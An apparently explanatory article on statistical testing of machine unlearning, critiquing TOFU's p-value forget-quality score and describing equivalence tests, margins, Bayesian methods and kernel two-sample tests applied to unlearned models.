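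In practice, matching models tend to score higher than this because both answer the same questions. A question whose answer is easy to guess shifts both models' ratios in the same direction, so the two lists resemble each other more than independent samples would. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is designed for independent samples, so this resemblance makes it less likely to reject the null.

TOFU's own checks show roughly how much two good models can differ. Maini and colleagues compared retrained models with one another on questions about authors that neither model had seen. With 40 questions, the p-values were 0.77 (a gap of 0.15) and 0.99 (a gap of 0.10). With 200 questions, the p-value was 0.87 (a gap of 0.06). All these models should get a full score for forgetting, but they still differ, partly because they trained on different numbers of authors and probably also because of seed noise.

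Four methods in *Nullify*'s table for the 5% split have scores of 0.79, 0.87, 0.96 and 0.99. Their gaps range from 0.065 down to 0.045, about the same as the 0.06 gap between two retrained models. The table bolds the highest score as the best result, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

A developer can also go looking for luck. *Nullify* has several adjustable settings, one of which controls how large a part of the activation space the method may alter. The paper tried five values of it on the 5% split:

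| Setting | Forget quality | Gap (*D*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.065 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

The main results use 0.75, which scored highest. The score rises and falls without an obvious pattern, and the best and worst gaps differ by the equivalent of eight questions out of 200. For each value, the paper also reports only the steering strength with the highest forget quality.

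Choosing settings this way is the reverse of p-hacking, in which a researcher tries analyses until one is significant. The usual correction for running many tests is to require stronger evidence before rejecting the null. Here that would make the problem worse, because it would make the non-significant result the developer wants easier to get.

The 1% split is also weak because its 40 questions concern only two authors, so they don't provide 40 independent observations. A method that works well on these two authors may do worse on others, and more questions about the same two wouldn't reveal that.

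### Which answers the test compares

Every truth ratio depends on one paraphrase and five wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote. A more natural paraphrase would lower the ratio, and more plausible wrong answers would raise it. Either change would affect both models' ratios, but not necessarily by the same amount, so *D* and the p-value could change too.

Fine-tuning makes a model especially likely to repeat the exact wording it trained on, so Maini and colleagues used a paraphrase as the reference answer instead of the original. But an unlearning method might suppress one wording of a fact and leave another untouched, and a high p-value applies only to the wording tested. Maini and colleagues also raise the possibility that unlearning changes a model's outputs only around a particular question, which would create "a false promise of unlearning".

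*Nullify* reports another measure that gives a less favourable result. It counts how often a model's output contains the exact words of the forgotten answer:

| How the tester asks | Original model | *Nullify* | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97.5% | 25.3% | 8.5% |
| Paraphrased question | 47.8% | 21.8% | 12.8% |
| Sentence to complete | 35.8% | 6.0% | 15.3% |

When asked a plain question, the unlearned model gives the forgotten answer 25.3% of the time, about three times the retrained model's 8.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 400 questions. If that was the number, a simple comparison gives a p-value below one in a billion. Two models can therefore pass as indistinguishable on their truth ratios even when they give the forgotten answer at clearly different rates.

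The paper also tried to extract the answers with six families of attack, such as role-play and prompts that supply the start of an answer. On average, the attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time against both the unlearned model (*Nullify*) and the retrained one, but only because large differences between the two cancel out. One family succeeded 22.2% of the time against *Nullify* and 8.7% against the retrained model, while another succeeded 3.0% of the time against *Nullify* and 21.0% against the retrained model.

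Turani and colleagues found a related difference when they tested GUARD-IT with attacks that try to distinguish forgotten examples from ones the model never saw. The attacks are scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored almost 1 before unlearning, but four of the five scored about 0.25 with GUARD-IT active. Scores that far below 0.5 still carry information about which examples were forgotten, because the method makes those examples look even less familiar than new ones. An attacker who knows this can reverse every answer and score about 0.75.

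### Replacing the p-value with a distance

One response to the sample-size problem is to report how far apart the two distributions are. *CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) extends TOFU with AI-generated pictures of the invented authors and drops the p-value from the forget quality metric.

Before choosing a measure for CLEAR, Dontsov and colleagues tested the p-value. They divided their data into ten equal parts and trained ten models, the first on one part, the second on two, and so on up to all ten. They then compared each model's truth ratios with those of the last model. A good measure should show the models getting steadily closer to the last one as they train on more of the data, but the p-value was the same for the models trained on 10% and 20% of the data and moved out of order around 60% and 80%. Two measures of distance worked better, and they chose one, the Jensen-Shannon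 distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. CLEAR's forget quality is 1 minus this distance.

The new score no longer falls just because a tester asks more questions, but it is hard to interpret. In CLEAR's main comparison, the retrained model scored 1.00 and the original model, before any unlearning, scored 0.85. None of the 11 unlearning methods scored above 0.85. One of them, DPO, lowered a combined measure of knowledge about the forgotten people from 0.35 to 0.22, most of the way to the retrained model's 0.19, yet its forget quality score only moved from 0.85 to 0.84. With a different model, the score before unlearning was 0.97.

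A distance alone doesn't show whether a model has forgotten enough. The tester also needs an equivalence margin, the largest distance that would still count as the same, and CLEAR doesn't set one. The omission is at least easy to see in its results, because readers wouldn't mistake 0.85 for a verdict on whether the model has forgotten enough, as people do with a p-value above 0.05.

Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, limit the difference in advance instead of testing for it afterwards. They object that most unlearning methods offer only empirical evidence of forgetting. Their own approach uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. For any two datasets that differ by one person's record, and any set of possible results:

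P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 1, including the record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times. Al Mahmud and colleagues cite the inventors of differential privacy, who consider the guarantee too weak to be effective when ε is above 10. The developer trains a base model under such a guarantee by adding noise to the training text or the training process, then handles each later request by fine-tuning on the data to be kept. This takes about half as much computation as retraining.

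Unlike a high p-value, this guarantee doesn't depend on how many questions a tester asks. But the developer has to build it in from the start, so it can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. The guarantee also weakens as ε grows, and with a large ε it is still true but nearly worthless.

### The case for keeping the score

A more rigorous check would compare many unlearned models with many retrained ones. Maini and colleagues mention a 2023 competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies of a model. That is impractical with large language models, so TOFU uses forget quality, which needs only one retrained model.

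Forget quality is also low for some failures that score well on simpler measures. On the 5% split, Turani and colleagues found that gradient ascent destroyed the model. The model scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure of how little it remembered, but its forget quality was about 10⁻¹¹⁹, the lowest value possible with 200 questions. Forget quality is low whether unlearning changes a model too much or too little to match the retrained one. Turani and colleagues also tried telling a model to refuse questions about the forgotten authors. Its forget quality was 0.003 on the 1% split, because the instruction left the probabilities of the answers largely unchanged.

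A low p-value is still good evidence against a claim that two models match, especially with few questions, because only large differences are detectable in a small sample. But it doesn't prove that the model remembers anything, as the pretrained model's failure in TOFU's own checks shows.

The score can also rank methods if they are all tested on the same number of questions, because a higher p-value then means a smaller *D*. With the 1-billion-parameter model on the 1% split, *D* was 0.15 for GUARD-IT and between 0.325 and 0.40 for 15 versions of methods that edit the model's parameters. This large difference favours GUARD-IT, though it doesn't show that GUARD-IT matches the retrained model. Small differences in score mean little, because with 40 questions *D* moves in steps of 0.025, and one step can halve the p-value. The 15 versions share only four scores.

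Since the ranking comes entirely from *D*, researchers would lose nothing by reporting *D* itself, with the number of questions and a confidence interval. For GUARD-IT's 0.15 with 40 questions, a rough 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.45, and its upper end is as large as the gap that Maini and colleagues found for a model that had unlearned nothing. For *Nullify*'s 0.055 with 400 questions, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.15. Both intervals treat the two models' ratios as independent, so they are probably somewhat too wide. *Nullify*'s result is much stronger evidence of a match on this measure, but its forget quality is lower, at 0.58 compared with 0.77 for GUARD-IT.

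## Equivalence tests: how they work and what they have shown about unlearned models

A non-significant result, including a high forget quality, puts no limit on how far apart two models might be. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the true difference is at least as large as an equivalence margin fixed in advance, and rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that the difference is smaller than the margin. Makers of generic drugs have used such tests for decades to show that the body absorbs their product about as well as the original. The two studies of unlearned models described below date from June and July 2026.

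### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test is TOST (two one-sided tests). Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared it with the power approach in 1987 and preferred TOST. Daniël Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017) introduced it to many psychologists.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a safety fine-tune left a model's exam accuracy unchanged to within 2 points. The claim could be false in either direction, so TOST has two null hypotheses. One is that the fine-tuned model is at least 2 points worse, and the other is that it is at least 2 points better. The developer has to reject both.

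Each test measures how far the observed difference (new score minus old score) is from one edge of the margin, in units of the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that difference:

statistic against "worse" = (difference + margin) / standard error

statistic against "better" = (margin − difference) / standard error

At the 5% level, both statistics must exceed 1.645, or slightly more in small samples. The overall p-value is the larger of the two p-values.

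For example, both models answer the same 2,100 questions. The original model gets 1,470 right (70.0%) and the fine-tuned model 1,460 (69.5%). The fine-tuned model gets 110 questions wrong that the original got right, and 100 right that the original got wrong. The difference is −0.48 points, with a standard error of 0.69 points. The test statistic is 2.2 against the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model is at least 2 points worse (p = 0.014), and 3.6 against the hypothesis that it is at least 2 points better (p = 0.0002). The TOST p-value is the larger of the two, 0.014, so the developer can say that the models are equivalent to within 2 points.

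Running two tests doesn't require a stricter significance level. The true difference can't be both at least 2 points worse and at least 2 points better, so at most one null is true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

A confidence interval gives the same answer more simply. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Here it runs from −1.6 to +0.7 points, which is inside ±2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end carries a 5% risk of error.

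In the exam from the first section, where accuracy fell from 70% to 62% after the fine-tune, the 90% interval for the change runs from a 3-point gain to a 19-point fall. Even if both scores had been 70%, the interval would have extended almost 11 points either way, because each model answered only 100 separate questions. No result could therefore have shown equivalence to within 10 points. Equivalence testing gives a developer who hopes to find no difference a good reason to run a large test.

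### When only one direction matters

A developer who doesn't mind if a fine-tune makes a model better at mathematics can use a non-inferiority test. This test keeps only the null hypothesis that the new model is worse by at least the margin, so only the lower end of the 90% interval matters. Drug researchers use it to show that a cheaper or safer treatment works nearly as well as the standard one.

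A non-inferiority test is the right way to check that fine-tuning did no serious harm to a model's mathematics, but it can't show that mathematics was unchanged, because a model that gained 10 points would also pass. It is also a poor fit for claims of forgetting, because an unlearned model can contain too little information about the forgotten data as well as too much, compared with the retrained model. The attacks on GUARD-IT showed that an attacker can exploit either difference.

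Repeated non-inferiority tests can hide a decline, a problem that drug researchers call biocreep. If a developer fine-tunes a model five times and each version is allowed to be up to 2 points worse than the one before, the last version could be almost 10 points worse than the original model. Comparing every version with the original avoids this.

### Four possible results

A difference test and an equivalence test check different things, so running both on one comparison can give any of four combinations of significant and non-significant results. In the examples below, the equivalence margin is 2 points, both models answer the same questions, and 10% of answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

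| Difference test | Equivalence test | Example | 90% interval (points) | What the developer can say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Passed | 0.5-point fall, 2,100 questions | −1.6 to +0.7 | Any change is smaller than 2 points |
| Significant | Passed | 1-point fall, 10,000 questions | −1.5 to −0.5 | The model got worse, but by less than 2 points |
| Significant | Not passed | 3-point fall, 2,100 questions | −4.1 to −1.9 | The model got worse, possibly by more than 2 points |
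| Not significant | Not passed | 1-point fall, 200 questions | −4.7 to +2.7 | Nothing either way |

A developer who runs only a difference test can't distinguish the top row from the bottom one. Both are "no significant difference".

The third row doesn't prove that the model changed by more than the margin. That would require the whole interval to lie outside the margin, as it would after a 5-point fall on 2,100 questions (−6.1 to −3.9).

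### How many questions a test needs

The sample size follows from the interval rule. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, so the models pass if the observed difference is closer to zero than the margin minus 1.645 standard errors. If the true difference is zero, the observed one falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, the margin therefore has to equal 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors. The standard error is the square root of the variance divided by the number of questions, which gives:

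number of questions = 2.93² × variance / margin² ≈ 8.6 × variance / margin²

When both models answer the same questions, each question scores +1 if the new model corrects an error, −1 if it makes a new one, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is almost exactly the share of answers that flip. If 10% flip and the margin is 2 points, the formula gives 8.6 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 2,100 questions.

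When each model gets different questions, the variance of the difference in accuracy also includes variation in question difficulty. At 70% accuracy, each model contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, for a total of 0.42, so each model needs about 9,000 questions.

| Margin | Same questions, 10% flip | Same questions, 20% flip | Separate questions, 70% accuracy (per model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,600 | 17,000 | 36,000 |
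| 2 points | 2,100 | 4,300 | 9,000 |
| 5 points | 340 | 690 | 1,400 |
| 10 points | 86 | 170 | 360 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. A non-inferiority test needs fewer questions, about 1,500 for the 2-point margin with 10% of answers flipping, because it can fail only if the observed difference is too large in one direction.

These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the developer has to guess the flip rate beforehand, and two models with equal scores can disagree on many questions. If 20% of answers flip instead of 10%, a test with 2,100 questions has only about a 31% chance of passing two models with the same true accuracy. Second, the formula assumes that the true difference is exactly zero, which is unlikely after any fine-tune. If the model's true accuracy fell by 1 point, which is within the margin, it would pass with 2,100 questions only 42%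 of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 6,200 questions.

### Which parameters an unlearning method changes

SalUn, a popular unlearning method, changes only the parameters that most affect a model's performance on the forget set, on the assumption that this selection makes forgetting more effective. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) used TOST to check that assumption in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They compared SalUn, which changed half of the parameters in their tests, with a method that changed a random half and one that could change all of them.

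All three versions were otherwise trained the same way, starting from the same original model and running for ten passes at the same learning rate, with wrong labels on the forget set and correct labels on the retain set. The models were small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The forget set was every training image of one class, such as cats. Habbati and colleagues used ten different classes from each collection as forget sets and repeated each run with three random seeds.

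All three versions never named the forgotten class, so the researchers looked for differences in the models' internal representations. For their main measure, prototype recovery, they averaged the representations of five images from the forgotten class and counted how many other images of that class they could identify using the average.

They wanted to show sameness and recognized that a non-significant difference would not establish it. They set a margin of 5 points in advance, slightly above the 3 to 4 points by which recovery typically varied between seeds on CIFAR-10. Averaging each class over its three seeds left ten paired observations for each collection. They note that the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) "appears not to have been used" for equivalence claims about unlearning, where researchers usually judge similarity by eye.

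| Model | Recovery on CIFAR-10 | Recovery on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random half changed | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| All parameters open to change | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained model | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

#### Equivalence on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, every pair of unlearned models passed the equivalence test with a p-value below 0.001. SalUn's selection of parameters made a difference of less than 5 points. But all three methods left recovery about 52 points higher than in the retrained model, so the models still represented the class internally even though it no longer appeared in their answers.

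The result is weakened because the original models scored about 94% on this measure and the unlearned models all stayed close to that ceiling, which left little room for them to differ. Another of the paper's experiments, using a version that could change only the early layers of the network, shows how much this matters. On CIFAR-10, that version scored 92.1% and passed as equivalent to SalUn (p = 0.003), but on CIFAR-100 it scored 59.0%, 33.5 points above SalUn.

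An equivalence test prevents noisy data from being mistaken for evidence of no difference, but it doesn't protect against a measure that barely responds to the difference in question. Two models that differ can easily pass on such a measure, and more data will only make the result look more convincing. An equivalence test therefore needs a positive control as much as a difference test does.

#### No verdict on CIFAR-100

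On CIFAR-100, none of the comparisons between the three methods showed a significant difference or equivalence. The differences in recovery were small, at 0.7 to 1.9 points, but recovery varied too much between classes to establish equivalence (TOST p = 0.08, 0.17 and 0.20). For SalUn against the version that could change every weight, the p-value of 0.20 implies a 90% confidence interval for the difference of about −8 to +4.5 points.

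Habbati and colleagues treat these results as inconclusive. They calculate that about 40 classes, four times as many as they used, would be enough for 80% power. That figure fits the formula for a single one-sided test. With their reported spread of 13 points, the TOST formula above gives 8.6 × 13² / 5², or about 58 classes.

One comparison did pass. A second rule the researchers tried for choosing parameters, based on Fisher information, was equivalent to SalUn on CIFAR-100 (p = 0.01). The two rules chose nearly the same parameters, so the resulting models probably varied together from class to class, which would make the difference between them less noisy.

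Habbati and colleagues base their conclusion about CIFAR-100 on a steadier measure, the success rate of a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal representations. The success rate differed by at most 0.6 points between the three methods (p < 0.001).

#### A gap of 0.0 points

SalUn and the retrained model both scored 25.5% on CIFAR-100, so the difference between them was not significant. Habbati and colleagues write that this should not count as evidence that SalUn works as well as retraining, though many papers would have reported it as a perfect match.

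Their main reason is that the measure reveals little on CIFAR-100, where many classes look alike and even an untrained network scores 22.4%. A model can therefore score 25.5% without having learned anything about the forgotten class. The linear probe did find a gap, recovering the class 92.5% of the time from SalUn and 87.4% from the retrained model.

The gap of 0.0 is also imprecise, as any other gap estimated from the same data would be. If the spread of 13 points applies to this comparison, the 90% interval runs from about −7.5 to 7.5 points, which is too wide to fit inside the margin.

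### Reading a failed equivalence test as a difference

A month earlier, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) had used TOST on unlearned models in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They wanted to know whether unlearning removes an author's style as well as the exact wording. They fine-tuned a small language model on passages from old Dutch books, in English and modern Dutch translations, and applied an unlearning method to about a quarter of the material. A second language model scored from 0 to 1 how closely the outputs resembled the source passages in style, narrative voice, characters, plot and other respects. Three further measures counted shared wording.

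The study used an equivalence margin of 0.1, roughly half a step on the judge's five-step scale. None of the 18 comparisons on the retain set, nine in each language, met that margin.

According to the paper, these tests compare the unlearned model with the model before it saw the books, but the baseline figures in its table are for the fine-tuned model just before unlearning. Plot similarity in English, for example, falls from 0.98 to 0.79, whereas the model that had never seen the books averaged only 0.27 on measures of content. So the tests check whether unlearning some of the books left the model's output on the others unchanged.

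Scharrenberg and Sun take the 18 failures as proof of a difference, and write that the tests "reject the hypothesis that the two are practically indistinguishable". TOST can't reject that hypothesis, because its null is that the models differ by at least 0.1. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data didn't rule out a difference that large. The usual mistake is the reverse, taking a failure to find a difference as proof that the models are the same.

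Readers can also use the published p-values to identify which of the 18 comparisons support a difference larger than the margin, because the p-value for that claim is 1 minus the TOST p-value.

| Comparison on the retain set | Before unlearning | After unlearning | TOST p | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, English | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | A fall of more than 0.1 (reverse p = 0.01) |
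| World-building, English | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.30 | A real fall, perhaps smaller than 0.1 |
| Writing style, Dutch | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.64 | Neither a fall nor equivalence |

Only three of the 18 comparisons show a fall larger than the 0.1 margin, and all three concern shared wording. In another eight, a separate difference test was significant, so the scores changed, but the change could be larger or smaller than 0.1. The remaining seven are inconclusive.

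Six of those seven are the Dutch results for style and content, which the paper interprets in opposite ways. It counts them as different because they failed the equivalence test, but elsewhere it describes most Dutch behaviour on the retain set as "statistically similar" after unlearning because the differences weren't significant. Both interpretations treat a failure to reject the null hypothesis as evidence that it is true.

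The paper's broader conclusion, that unlearning didn't return the model to its earlier state, is probably right for the retained books. After unlearning, outputs still scored about 0.8 for style and content, compared with 0.23 to 0.30 for a model that had never seen the books. The conclusion is less clear for the forget set, where the English model scored about 0.2 before it saw the books and the unlearned models averaged between 0.23 and 0.31. Some of those gaps could be within 0.1, but the published equivalence tests cover only the retain set.

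### Different but equivalent

With enough data, a tester can detect a difference and also show that it is smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) found this in a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean. Eight kinds of puzzle, such as sudoku, have the same structure in both languages, so a gap between a model's English and Korean scores should reflect the language of the prompt. The 12 models that scored high enough to compare answered 2,400 of these puzzles in each language.

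The gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 points in favour of English. All 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points, and the largest p-value was 0.0003 after correction for 12 tests. Choi and colleagues then ran a paired comparison on 900 puzzles that were identical in both languages. Four models showed significant differences, the largest 4.8 points, but all 12 were again equivalent to within 10 points.

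The evidence for a difference in those four models is fairly weak. Their p-values were between 0.01 and 0.04, and none would remain significant after correcting for 12 tests. Ten of the 12 models did better in English on the full set, which is stronger evidence, although their results aren't independent because they all answered the same puzzles. Language probably has a small effect, and an effect larger than 10 points is very unlikely.

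*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) gives a second example. It compared five designs for the router, the part of these language models that sends each word or piece of a word to a few of many small sub-networks. It measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. All ten pairs of designs were equivalent to within 0.03, and six of the ten also differed detectably, by at most 0.023. Some of those six differences may come from the random seed rather than the design, since two training runs of the same design differed by 0.013.

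A developer with a result like this for a safety fine-tune should report that accuracy fell by about 1 point and that a fall of 2 points or more is unlikely, rather than write "no difference". Reporting both facts is more informative than writing "significant" or "equivalent" alone.

### Are margins arbitrary?

The most common complaint about equivalence tests, that the result depends on a margin somebody made up, is correct. PsychoSafe's loss of about 4 points on a general knowledge exam could pass with a margin of 10 and would fail with a margin of 2. Ternovtsii and Bilak also tested a standard design with more parameters, which beat the best of their five by 0.033, just outside their margin of 0.03. They cite this as evidence that their test could detect a real difference. With a margin of 0.05, that design would probably have counted as equivalent.

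Someone who concludes "the same" from a non-significant result, without setting a margin, is still accepting differences up to some size, and that size depends on how noisy the test was. TOFU's pass mark therefore allows a larger gap on a smaller forget set, although nobody decided that it should. An equivalence test states its margin, so readers can at least dispute it.

Readers who disagree with the margin can judge the result by its 90% interval. The distance from zero to the farther end of the interval is the smallest margin the result could have met. It is 1.6 points for the exam with 2,100 questions and 19 points for the one with 100, so a reader who would accept a 3-point change would accept the first result but not the second. A developer can't set the margin this way, though, because a model would always pass a test whose margin was chosen to fit the interval.

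Shared conventions also help. Drug regulators generally require the 90% confidence interval for a generic drug's average absorption, as a percentage of the original's, to lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are round numbers chosen by convention, but they apply to every company, so none can adjust them to suit its own product. Unlearning and safety fine-tuning have no such convention.

### Seed noise and harm

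Habbati and colleagues based their margin on seed noise, reasoning that if two training runs of the same method differ by 3 or 4 points, a difference of that size between two methods means little. This works well when "forgotten" means that nobody could tell the unlearned model from another retrained one, because the variation among retrained models is then the natural standard. A margin much smaller than seed noise would also be impractical, since two single retrained models would often fail an equivalence test against each other.

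But seed noise is unrelated to how much harm a difference does. Suppose a model helps with 1% of dangerous requests and this rate varies by 2 percentage points between seeds. With a margin of 2 points, a fine-tuned model could help with almost 3% of such requests, nearly three times as many, and still count as unchanged. Habbati and colleagues say that 5 points is smaller than any difference that would matter to an attacker, but they don't show how they know this.

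A margin based on noise also brings back the problem that equivalence tests were meant to solve, because noisier data widen the margin and make equivalence easier to show. On CIFAR-100, recovery for a single class sometimes varied by 20 to 44 points between seeds, so a separate margin set by the same rule would have been much wider. Habbati and colleagues avoided this by using a 5-point margin for both datasets.

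The other margins in this section aren't based on harm either. Choi and colleagues based theirs on the tolerance they used to set the difficulty of their puzzles, and Scharrenberg and Sun based theirs on the steps of a rating scale. It is safer to decide first how large a difference would change a decision, such as whether to release the model or accept that a company has deleted a person's data. If seed noise exceeds that difference, the developer needs more training runs or a better measure, not a wider margin.

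### Power calculated after the test

Some researchers defend a non-significant result by calculating the test's power afterwards, using the observed difference as the true one. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey showed in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that this adds no information, because the p-value already determines the observed power. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and the exam result's p-value of 0.23 corresponds to about 22%. A non-significant result therefore always has low observed power, however large the study.

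Observed power can even mislead. Among non-significant results, those with the highest observed power have the smallest p-values, and so the most evidence of a difference, yet people tend to trust a non-significant result more when the power was high.

Hoenig and Heisey also object to a more sensible practice, calculating after a study how likely the test was to detect some difference of independent interest. This calculation is informative about the test. In the trial with 153 novices, low power was a good reason not to take the main result as proof of no effect. But the trial's confidence interval supported the same caution and also used the data. Power calculations are most useful before a study, when there is no interval yet.

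### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a hypothesis is true, which many people mistake a p-value for. The tester starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible difference between the models was beforehand, and updates it with the data. If every difference was equally plausible, the result with 2,100 questions gives a probability of about 99% that the two models are within 2 points of each other. For the exam with 100 questions on each side, the probability is about 12%.

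The prior can also include a suspicion that safety training does damage. If the tester expected a fall of about 3 points, give or take 2, the result with 2,100 questions would still give a 97% probability that the change is smaller than 2 points, because the prior has little effect with so much data. The method needs a margin just as TOST does, so it is open to the same complaint that the margin is arbitrary.

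A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, usually "the difference is exactly zero" and "there is some difference". Unlike a p-value, it can favour the null. It doesn't need a margin, but the tester has to say how large a difference would typically be if there were one. A vague expectation of large differences makes the null look better. For the result with 2,100 questions, the Bayes factor favours "no difference" by 2.5 to one if the tester expects differences of about 2 points, 6 to one for about 5 points, and 11 to one for about 10 points.

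Whether the difference is exactly zero also rarely matters, because almost any fine-tune changes a model a little. In the example with a 1-point fall on 10,000 questions, the Bayes factor favours a difference by about nine to one, assuming differences are typically about 5 points. Yet the 90% interval lies entirely inside the 2-point margin, so a developer who had promised to keep the change below 2 points would have kept that promise.

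## Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one

An equivalence test checks one score at a time, such as exam accuracy. The usual definition of unlearning is stricter because it covers any difference between what an unlearned model and a retrained model might do. Researchers have mostly tested whether a model meets it by looking for a difference and treating a failure to find one as success.

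### Why retraining is the standard

A retrained model never saw the forget set, so anything it knows about those data came from somewhere else. This makes it a better standard for unlearning than wrong answers on the forget set, as *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper studies models that predict the properties of materials, many of which have close chemical relatives. In simulated data, the researchers deleted one record, retrained the model and measured its error on that record. The median error was 33% of the model's usual test error if the record had no relatives, and 4% if one relative remained. An unlearned model that still answers correctly about the deleted data may therefore have forgotten them completely.

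The definition of unlearning compares the distribution of unlearned models with that of retrained models over many training runs. A common version uses the ε of differential privacy to limit how much the two distributions can differ. No result can be more than e^ε times as likely from one kind of model as from the other, so the distributions must be identical at ε = 0, and the limit is about 1.11 times at ε = 0.1.

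A guarantee of this kind covers every score at once. If retrained models give a forgotten answer 10% of the time, a theorem proved by Polat and colleagues implies that unlearned models must give it between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time at ε = 0.1, and between 3.7% and 27% of the time at ε = 1.

So ε works like an equivalence margin. To support a claim of unlearning, a test would have to reject the null hypothesis that the distributions are further apart than ε allows. The tests below use the opposite null hypothesis.

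### How a two-sample kernel test works

A two-sample test checks whether two groups of observations could have come from the same distribution. In *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Mónica Ribero, Antonin Schrab and Arthur Gretton use such tests on unlearning. Each observation is a separately trained model, which they represent as a point with ten coordinates. The best-known kernel test, based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), has three steps:

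1. The tester calculates how similar each pair of points is, using a function called a kernel. A common choice is exp(−distance² / bandwidth²), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth sets how close two points must be to count as similar.
2. The tester adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If similarity averages 0.60 within each group and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.10. If the distributions are identical, the result should be close to 0.
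3. The tester shuffles the models between the groups many times and recalculates the result. The p-value is the share of groupings, including the real one, that give a result at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling holds the false-alarm rate at the chosen level with any number of models, but the test's power depends on the statistic. MMD detects broad shifts well but can miss a few outliers. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton therefore also used three statistics that estimate how much more likely each result is in one group than in the other. Two of these, DrMMD and KALE, are smoothed versions of two standard measures of the distance between distributions. The third, the hockey-stick statistic, counts only results that are more than e^ε times as likely in one group as in the other, so it is the only one of the four that can allow for an ε above 0.

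### Ten forgotten images

For their unlearning experiment, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tried to make them forget ten randomly chosen images. They used four simple unlearning methods:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set.
- Pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the forget set.
- SSD (selective synaptic dampening) weakens the parameters that matter most for the forget set.
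- Random labelling trains the model on the forgotten images with random labels, then fine-tunes it on the retain set.

They also retrained models without the ten images in two slightly different ways, one with half as many passes through the data and the other with batches of 256 images instead of 128. These models can't have memorized the images, because the images weren't in their training data.

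The researchers produced 5,000 models of each kind and split them into ten groups of 500 so that they could run every test ten times. Each run compared 500 models of one kind with 500 models retrained in the standard way. The table shows in how many of the ten runs the difference was significant.

| Compared with standard retraining | MMD, DrMMD and hockey-stick, ε = 0 (each) | KALE, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 |
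|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Pruning | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| SSD | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Random labelling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained, half as many passes | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Retrained, larger batches | 10 | 0 | 4 |

#### A pass from a weak test

A developer who used only KALE would have found no significant difference for pruning, SSD or random labelling in any of the ten runs. With the other three statistics, the difference was significant every time on the same models. KALE's results therefore reflect its low power on this problem. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton suggest that KALE may work poorly with ten coordinates, or that the ratio it estimates may be numerically unstable here.

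Whether KALE or MMD has more power depends on the kind of difference being tested. On a particle physics benchmark, KALE detected one small anomaly 33% of the time, compared with 3% for MMD. For a larger anomaly, MMD did better, at 62% compared with 32%. Testers usually don't know what kind of difference to expect, so they can't assume that a statistic's power on one problem will hold on another. A developer who hopes to pass also has an incentive to choose the statistic least likely to detect a difference.

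The test in the last column allows for a small difference, but passing it doesn't show that the models are within ε of each other. That is the null hypothesis, so a pass means only that the test didn't detect a larger difference. Random labelling passed all ten runs at ε = 0.1, but ten runs are few. Even if the test would reject random labelling 30% of the time, all ten runs would pass in about one of every 35 such sets.

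Another of the paper's experiments works as a positive control for the hockey-stick test, applying it to six privacy procedures with known flaws. With 500 samples from each distribution, the test detected three of the flaws between 79% and 100% of the time, and the other three less than 10% of the time. With 5,000 samples, it still missed those three more than 80% of the time. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, presents the detection of one of the three as a success, because earlier methods needed millions of samples to detect it. That is progress, but the detection rate was 17.5%, so an auditor who ran the test once would probably have passed the faulty procedure.

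#### A rejection for a harmless difference

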